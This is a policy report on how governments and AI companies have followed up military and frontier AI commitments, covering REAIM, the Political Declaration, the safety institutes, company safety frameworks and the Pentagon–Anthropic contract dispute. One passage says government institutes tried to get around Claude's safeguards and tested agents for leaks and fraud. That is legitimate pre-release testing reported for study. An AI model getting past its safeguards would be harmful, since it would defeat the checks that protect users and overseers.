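The states that endorsed the Political Declaration held their first plenary near Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants by Akin's count. Officials from 46 endorsing governments and 14 observer countries attended, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The meeting was closed to outsiders. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened it, saw this as the format's main advantage over REAIM because governments could discuss their difficulties privately.

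The delegates divided the work among three groups.

| Group | Lead states in March 2024 | Measures covered |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, auditable documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal compliance, review by senior officials, unintended bias |

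Each group took three of the Declaration's ten measures, leaving only the general promise to adopt the principles unassigned. The United States kept the most technical subjects. Its officials showed the other delegations the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide to putting the principles into practice. The Pentagon was making much of it freely available, so a small defence ministry could use those parts. The groups were to spend a year gathering feedback for a second plenary in 2025, at a place still to be chosen.

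There is no public record that the second plenary took place or that any of the groups has met since January 2025, and the groups have published no guidance. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a preview of the A Coruña summit, says the process stopped when the American administration changed.

Austria gave the fullest account of what any group did, in a submission to the UN secretary-general written before May 2025. By then Germany had joined Austria as co-chair of the oversight group, and the two had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices". Austria did not say when the group last met. Canada answered the same UN request without mentioning the Declaration or the group it was supposed to be leading. Shortly after the A Coruña summit, Horowitz and Kahn referred in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* to the capacity-building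 work "previously done" under the Declaration.

Officials in Vienna and Berlin may still be talking to each other. But the groups met in private and published nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether they still meet or have dissolved.

### REAIM between summits

REAIM relies on its host governments and on outside institutes for work between summits. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has advised all three hosts. It also ran the 2025 regional consultations, as UNIDIR (2026) describes in its account of the A Coruña summit. An earlier round took place in 2024, and Kenya hosted the African meeting both times.

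UNIDIR's summary of the 2025 round of consultations, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, covers practical matters such as procurement and incident response. It includes figures on which kinds of assurance matter most to states when they buy different military AI systems. The consultations also reached governments that have little say in drafting summit texts. They collected views and existing policies, but nobody used them to check whether a state had done what it endorsed.

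The most ambitious attempt at follow-up was the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the 2023 summit. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The 17 other commissioners included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Horowitz, co-author of the article on global cooperation. An advisory group of 31 experts supported them. The commissioners met in five regions from July 2024. Defence or foreign ministries from six countries, including Britain, Kenya and Singapore but not the United States, commented on their work.

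In GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commissioners made five core recommendations. RSIS compared these with the Pathways to Action and found that states had taken up two: to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. It found three missing:

- **Nuclear weapons.** States should agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
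- **A permanent dialogue.** States, armed forces, companies and civil society should have a standing forum. It could start from a yearly REAIM meeting and later find a place in an existing secretariat or the UN system.
- **A central expert network.** A coordinating hub should connect specialists who can help states build expertise.

Two of the three missing recommendations were follow-up mechanisms. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for new multilateral bodies. This is plausible, since each ministry can decide how much to spend on a training rule, but a secretariat needs a shared budget. In the Pathways, REAIM only took note of the commission's report, but it encouraged regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. These could do some of the expert network's job, but without a central hub, nobody is responsible for ensuring they do.

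The nuclear recommendation was less strict than its heading suggests. In their explanation, the commissioners accepted "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", and a national declaration would not normally bind a state under international law. Even so, the recommendation had little chance. Just Security reports that China objected to the 2024 Blueprint mainly because of its language on the same subject, which was much softer.

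The commission closed in September 2025, when it published its report. HCSS, which had supplied its three-person secretariat, now lists the commission as a former project. When governments finished the Pathways five months later, no commissioners were in office to press them.

REAIM has not confirmed a host for its fourth summit. When RSIS wrote in late February 2026, there was no sign of one, and it was unclear whether states wanted another summit. Kenya now looks like the strongest candidate. Ndege (2026), in *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi*, placed the next stage of the debate there, and Kenya has experience from the regional consultations. The summits also have to share diplomats' time with the UN talks on military AI, a new forum that Vestner and Cleobury (2026) discuss in *AI in the Military Domain*.

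### The frontier summits and the International AI Safety Report

The frontier summits have a firmer schedule, with hosts arranged for 2027 and 2028, but they have been less reliable at revisiting earlier promises. The Paris statement, for example, contains none of the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose by then. The French organisers had other priorities, and nobody else was responsible for keeping the subject on the agenda.

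The International AI Safety Report has lasted better. Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science on advanced AI, and the British government has provided the secretariat. Participating governments nominate members of an advisory panel, while independent researchers write the text.

The International AI Safety Report came out as an interim version in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and as a first full edition in January 2025. That edition had 96 contributing experts, with panel members nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. A year proved too long between editions, so two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025. The second full edition, with more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

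The International AI Safety Report summarises what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work. It does not recommend policies or assess whether a particular government or company has kept its promises. Bruun and colleagues compare it with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. Yoshua Bengio's team, which writes the AI report, doesn't need that approval, so it can work faster and write more freely, but governments also find it easier to treat the findings as somebody else's opinion. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

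The Global Commission recommended what states should do, including creating new bodies, but disbanded after publishing one main report. Bengio's group, by contrast, has continued to publish while avoiding recommendations. A recurring report is probably better suited to a technology that changes within months, since even excellent recommendations from September 2025 don't cover systems that armies bought a year later.

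The UN's new scientific panel on AI may eventually overlap with Bengio's report. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in early 2026, and like the report, it will avoid prescribing policy. It has a broader political base than the report, which has a British secretariat. But its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it cannot replace the Global Commission.

### The safety institutes and their network

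AI safety institutes are the strongest mechanism on either track. Britain announced the first at Bletchley, building on a government taskforce that had started with £100 million. The United States announced its own the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

Both institutes could soon test commercial models before the public had them. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their staff gave the models tasks in biology, cyberattack and software development to find out how capable they were, and tried to get around the safeguards on Claude. They passed their findings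 to the developers, who decided how to respond.

The international network that leaders had proposed in Seoul met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member.

The members have run three joint testing exercises:

- **November 2024.** American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. Small differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the result.
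- **February 2025.** The members tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English.
- **July 2025.** The members turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

The first result matters for any future agreement because, if two governments can get different scores from the same model, they cannot enforce a common risk threshold until they agree on how to measure risk. The exercises were about methods, however. In the first two, the members used models whose weights anyone could download, so they needed no special access, and they did not check whether a company had kept its Seoul pledge.

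All three names lost the word "safety" within a year. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a fairly modest change, because the institute had always tested for dangerous capabilities.

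The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and is companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. But it also assesses foreign AI systems and is supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome" regulation abroad. In September it published an evaluation that judged models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Other countries have less reason to accept test results as neutral when a government runs the tests for competitive reasons, even if the tests are careful.

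In December 2025 the members also renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes the joint exercises quite accurately.

### Staff, money and access

The two tracks are furthest apart in resources.

| Mechanism | People | Money | Access to AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration working groups | Officials from the lead states | No common budget announced | Each ministry can inspect its own systems |
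| Global Commission on REAIM | 18 commissioners and a secretariat of three, until September 2025 | Dutch government, with help from partner institutes | None of its own |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts and a secretariat in Britain | British government | Mostly published evidence |
| British institute | More than 100 technical staff | £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it | Models before release, if companies agree |
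| American institute | Staff within a federal standards agency | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | Models before release, if companies agree |

A defence ministry will rarely let a foreign official inspect its targeting software, because an adversary could exploit any weakness that leaked. Members of the working groups could share methods, such as the Pentagon's toolkit, but they could not check how other members were applying them.

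A company with a frontier model can be more open because it plans to sell access to millions of people anyway and can let an institute test the model without handing over the weights. But the institutes have no power of their own to compel cooperation, so a developer that dislikes the process can offer less time, withhold internal details or decline the next test.

Money matters less than these differences suggest. An institute with five times the budget would still need a company's permission to examine its systems, and a well-funded REAIM secretariat would still have no access to anyone's targeting software. Money does pay for technical staff who understand the systems well enough to ask good questions, and REAIM has none of its own.

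### Do institutes outlast changes of government?

Institutes may be more likely than working groups to survive elections. The change of US administration in January 2025 ended the Declaration process but left the testing institute in place, with a new name and new priorities. Britain's institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024.

There are good reasons why it might be true in general. A minister who closes an institute has to dismiss people, cancel contracts and explain the decision, while an official can end a working group just by not sending any more invitations. Institutes can also make themselves useful to a new government with different aims, as the American centre did when it tested Chinese models.

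But the evidence is thin, since it comes from only one failed process and two institutes. The new American administration also particularly disliked international rules on military AI. Just Security reports that in late 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on the subject that the United States had previously supported, and warned of "a global governance regime". An institute devoted to the Political Declaration might not have survived the administration's opposition either.

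REAIM is a partial counterexample because it has continued through changes of government in both the Netherlands and South Korea, even though it is only a series of meetings, the weakest kind of mechanism. Spain took over as host, and no single country could end the series by losing interest. Five states led the Declaration's groups at the start and Germany joined them later, but the United States had written the text, convened the plenary and supplied much of the expertise. When the United States withdrew, none of the others visibly took its place.

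Dependence on one government therefore seems to matter at least as much as the type of mechanism. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over some of the Declaration's capacity-building work, which would reduce that dependence. They note that middle powers have led REAIM from the beginning, and think those countries should go ahead whether or not the United States and China take much part. Just Security also argues that REAIM should take over the operational questions, and suggests a year-round dialogue as a more ambitious option. Either plan would need staff, which states declined to pay for in the Pathways.

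Survival is also a low standard for judging these institutions. The American centre kept its place in the bureaucracy and much of its testing work, but the US government no longer describes the centre's purpose in the terms that leaders used at Seoul. That change could matter more than the centre's survival to someone who wants to know whether anyone is still following up the Seoul promises.

### Where companies fit in

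On the frontier track, companies made the most specific promises, and they also supply the models for government tests. They have their own follow-up body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2024, three months before the safety frameworks were due, the Forum published guidance on what such a framework should contain, so the developers helped set the standard for keeping their own promise. Outside groups have since graded the frameworks.

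Companies had made no comparable promises on the military track. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office tried to fill this gap at A Coruña with UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a proposed set of voluntary guidelines. It is meant to give companies a common baseline of conduct and help governments buy AI responsibly. Guidelines for industry matter because suppliers choose the training data, design the interface and often maintain the system after delivery, while most of the REAIM recommendations are for the armed forces that use it.

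The framework is still at an early stage. Collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation joined a private discussion before the launch, and UNIDIR was looking for more. It assured companies that taking part would not imply endorsement or any binding commitment. This makes companies easier to recruit, but it also lets them help write the guidelines and then ignore them. The guidelines will probably have the most influence if defence ministries write them into procurement contracts.

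UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), like the rest of the military track, treats companies as partners whose knowledge governments need. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, examines the danger that companies will gain "undue influence over policies, norms and standard-setting". Governments have insisted in UN discussions that they alone will make the decisions. Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control is not enough, because an official who relies on a supplier to explain the technology may adopt the supplier's view of which rules are workable. They want policymakers to deal with companies from a position of "informed authority".

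This test is persuasive and also applies to the frontier track. The safety institutes are exposed to capture because they need the companies' cooperation and recruit from the same small pool of specialists. But their staff can run a model themselves to check whether the developer's description is accurate. A diplomat at a REAIM summit usually can't do this, and may come from a country whose defence ministry has no AI testers.

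SIPRI (2026) has tried to bring the two sides together without leaving governments to rely on companies alone. In September 2026 it held a closed two-day dialogue in Stockholm, where officials, companies, academics and experts from bodies such as the Red Cross and NATO discussed how far the laws of war influence the design and purchase of military AI. SIPRI plans to draw recommendations for states from the wider project. To use them, governments will need their own engineers to judge what suppliers tell them.

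## Whether anyone can tell if the promises were kept

A government or company can be held accountable for a promise only if the promise is specific enough to break, outsiders can see whether it was kept, and breaking it has consequences for whoever made it. Outsiders could check some of the frontier companies' promises, and several groups have done so. Most of the conduct covered by the military declarations is secret. The consequences of breaking either kind of promise have so far been very small.

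### How many companies published a framework

The promise with a deadline was the easiest to check. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists these frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, the list included 12 of the 20 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By that count, at most 12 companies met the deadline, and xAI's framework was still marked as a draft.

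Two more companies had published something more limited. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. These six included all three Chinese signatories.

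METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) again counted 12 at the end of the year, though xAI had by then replaced its draft with a version that the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates to 20 August. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

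The commitments have no procedure for warning or removing a company that misses the deadline, so the companies that missed it can still call themselves signatories.

### What the frameworks contain

METR also checked which of nine common elements each framework contained. Its comparison from December 2025 gives the following picture.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
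| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
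| Internal or external oversight | 12 | – |
| A process for updates | 12 | – |

Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with all nine elements on METR's list: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The list differs from the Seoul commitments, but thresholds and a promise to stop are central to both. Cohere's framework is the furthest from what the companies agreed at Seoul. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly not the catastrophic risks that other companies set thresholds for.

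METR recorded whether an element was present but did not grade its quality, and a threshold can be present but hard to apply. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, a model crossed one of the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Two competent testers could disagree about whether the same results showed significant help. OpenAI's equivalent gives testers a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, but they still have to decide how much extra help is "meaningful". xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check, but a company can choose a benchmark that doesn't measure the danger.

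### How outsiders have graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known grades. For the July 2026 edition of its index, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

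| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed the commitments | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes | No |

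Whether a company signed is a poor guide to these grades. Mistral signed and came last, below two Chinese companies that never signed. Whether a company published a framework is a better guide, at least to the framework grade, but xAI's case shows that it is imperfect. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) rated xAI's framework "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answers. In July 2026 the institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release.

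The grades also have weaknesses. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody else can reproduce the result. The index also covers much more than the Seoul commitments, including user privacy, watermarking and whistleblower policies, so a company could keep every promise it made at Seoul and still get a C.

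In a narrower test, one academic team scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House, beginning in 2023. The rubric was based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero. A zero means that a company had disclosed nothing the researchers could credit, so an outsider can't distinguish a company with excellent but undisclosed security from one with no security at all.

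Another group of researchers assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%. The criteria are a harsh standard for documents that most companies wrote within a year, and the companies never promised to meet them. The low scores are therefore better evidence that the promises were modest than that anyone broke them.

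### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later and a more detailed version at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and to explain what role outsiders, including governments, played in assessing the risks. The signatories thought publishing a report weeks after release defeated the purpose.

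Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. In the spring it had explained the missing card differently, saying that the March version was "experimental" and that documentation would come when the model was generally available.

The letter is convincing about the purpose of the promise, because the public was already using the model and faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. But the wording favors Google, because the companies agreed to report without setting a deadline for individual models. Google could therefore publish late and say, without obvious dishonesty, that it had kept its word.

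Outsiders could see the delay because anyone could check that the card was missing. But the complaint brought Google little more than bad publicity. The parliamentarians could not compel an answer under the commitments, and the AI Security Institute had no power to hold back the model.

### When companies rewrite their promises

The more serious dispute is about promises to stop. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. One of its reviewers wrote that the shifting standards had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The four companies are among the six whose frameworks had contained all nine of METR's elements. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

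The companies' main reason for loosening their commitments is competition. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly announces the decision. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that stopping while its competitors continued would help nobody. Both companies have since endorsed the option of a pause if other leading developers, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The institute points out that these proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

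The argument about competition has some force. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make a biological weapon, a second such model may add little to the danger, and a careful company that stops also loses influence over how the technology develops. But the companies knew they had competitors when they made the commitments in 2024. A promise to stop only if everyone else stops is much weaker, and it depends on an agreement that does not exist.

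Whether a company breaks the Seoul commitments by rewriting its safety framework depends on what it changes. The commitments let companies revise their approach if they do so publicly and give reasons, so a company can raise a threshold because better tests have shown the old one to be too cautious. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable is in the commitments themselves, and removing it from a company's own framework does not release the company from what it signed with 19 others. On this reading, a company that drops the promise has broken it in substance, even if it followed the procedure for changes. A company would strictly violate the promise only by going ahead with a model it had judged too dangerous, and no signatory has announced such a judgement.

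Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by one of its security standards on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been sensible, but a standard constrains a company less if the company can adjust it just before it starts to apply. Outsiders can see the date of a revision and the stated reasons, but not the internal test results that might have prompted it.

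### What national policies reveal about the military promises

There is no public record of any state reporting, measure by measure, on how it has carried out the Political Declaration. The endorsing states promised to "release appropriate information" about this but set no format or deadline, so it is hard to call it a breach even if a state publishes nothing. The nearest evidence comes from national policies on military AI.

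The American policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09. Its reviews by senior officials and detailed rules on testing and training fit the Declaration well, but the Pentagon issued the current version on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Declaration. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this version did not radically change the original 2012 policy. The directive is therefore evidence that American policy matched the promise, but not that the policy changed because of it.

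Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024, a year after Britain endorsed the Declaration. It sets out how defence organisations should apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI and makes named senior officers responsible for doing so. These provisions are close to the Declaration's, and the Declaration came early enough that it could have influenced them. But the ministry had adopted the principles in 2022, so it would probably have written rules to implement them anyway.

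An outsider can learn from these documents what officials are supposed to do, but almost everything that would show whether they did it is secret, including which systems were reviewed, whether any failed, what the tests found and how well the operators were trained. The American directive also allows a senior official to waive the review for urgent military need, and the public might not learn of a waiver. Some of this secrecy is justified, but yearly totals would be much less sensitive. A ministry could publish how many systems it reviewed, rejected or exempted without describing any of them.

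A government can also change its policy more quietly than a company is supposed to change its framework. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, as part of an effort to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He had received no reply when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* appeared the following week.

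A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. The other states that endorsed the Declaration have no right to an explanation of any change to the directive. They could compare the new version with the old one and complain about any weaker rules on testing, but only if the Pentagon published it.

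### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, a contract dispute showed outsiders in unusual detail how a military and a frontier AI company disagree about limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed many uses that it forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

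The Pentagon wanted both removed. In the autumn of 2025 its negotiators told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language. The Pentagon was pressing four leading developers, including Anthropic, to accept the same terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

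Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company to request an exception in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for a role in approving military operations. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

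On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

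*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, OpenAI's national security chief said the deal limited its models to the cloud, which would keep them from being built directly into weapons. That limit is easier to verify than a ban on a type of use, because OpenAI knows where its models run, but it does less to limit what officers do with the models' answers.

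Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose such broad penalties.

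In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found no bad motive was needed under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority also reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

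The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree.

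Nobody appears to have invoked the Political Declaration in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although the United States wrote it and it covers the same subject. The two sides argued about contract terms, procurement law and the Constitution. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) used the case to show how little non-binding texts constrain anyone, but its example of such a text was the New Delhi Declaration.

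The Political Declaration's measures on defined uses and testing would have been relevant. A contract for "all lawful uses" does not contradict them, because the Pentagon could still define and test each use separately. But such testing should settle claims like Amodei's that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and another endorsing government could have asked whether the Pentagon had done it. The Pentagon could have answered that the question was premature. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

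Anthropic's two prohibitions were more specific than anything in the Declaration, and they were binding because they were in a contract. The company still could not tell whether the Pentagon respected them. Lin's order records that Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, after a strike during the campaign against Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei acknowledged that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates insisting on those lines has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

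## Whether the military commitments became legal obligations

States have not turned any of the military declarations into a treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have supported resolutions that create no duties for armed forces. The parties to the CCW met in November 2026 and postponed deciding whether their text on autonomous weapons will be binding. Some defence ministries have binding rules on military AI, but the best-known example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, is older than the declaration it resembles.

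### The REAIM founders at the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed their first resolution on military AI in autumn 2024, shortly after the REAIM summit in Seoul. The UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239, with the United States voting in favour and Russia against. The resolution led to the secretary-general's 2025 report on governments' views of military AI.

In 2025 the sponsors introduced an updated text that added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The First Committee, where UN members deal with disarmament and security, approved it on 6 November by 166 votes to 5. The full General Assembly adopted it in December by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, as resolution 80/58, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025)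 lists the five opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China, which had not endorsed the Blueprint for Action, neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats gave the reasons for changing sides in the United States' *Explanation of vote*. They wrote that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". They feared that the resolution was a first step towards a global regime with central control over AI and American soldiers. They argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. They also called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI and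 welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN.

The resolution provided for a meeting and a written summary by UN staff, and gave the UN no control over any country's AI. The American objection is therefore about where the process might lead, which the sponsors had left open. Before the vote, the Dutch delegate had described a gradual process for states that were moving at different speeds. "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", the delegate said, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), adding that states should define one together as their understanding developed. This commits no one to a treaty but leaves one possible, so a government that opposes all binding rules has some reason to object at the first step.

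The American preference for talks outside the UN is less convincing, because REAIM is outside the UN and the United States still declined to endorse its Pathways to Action at A Coruña, three months after the committee vote.

Russia's delegate raised different objections, complaining that the resolution promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the concept of responsible use, with criteria not found in international humanitarian law. The delegate also objected to passages supporting REAIM, which Russia considers an exclusive club, and thought the sponsors had exaggerated the risks, since AI could make weapons less prone to error. Russia would have preferred to discuss the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission, at no extra cost. Iran planned to abstain on the resolution as a whole but vote against every paragraph containing the term "responsible". Belarus complained that the sponsors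 had not defined their key concepts.

These complaints are good evidence of REAIM's influence, because they show that its vocabulary and references to its summits had reached the UN text. Russia and Iran objected to the vocabulary, and Russia also objected to the references.

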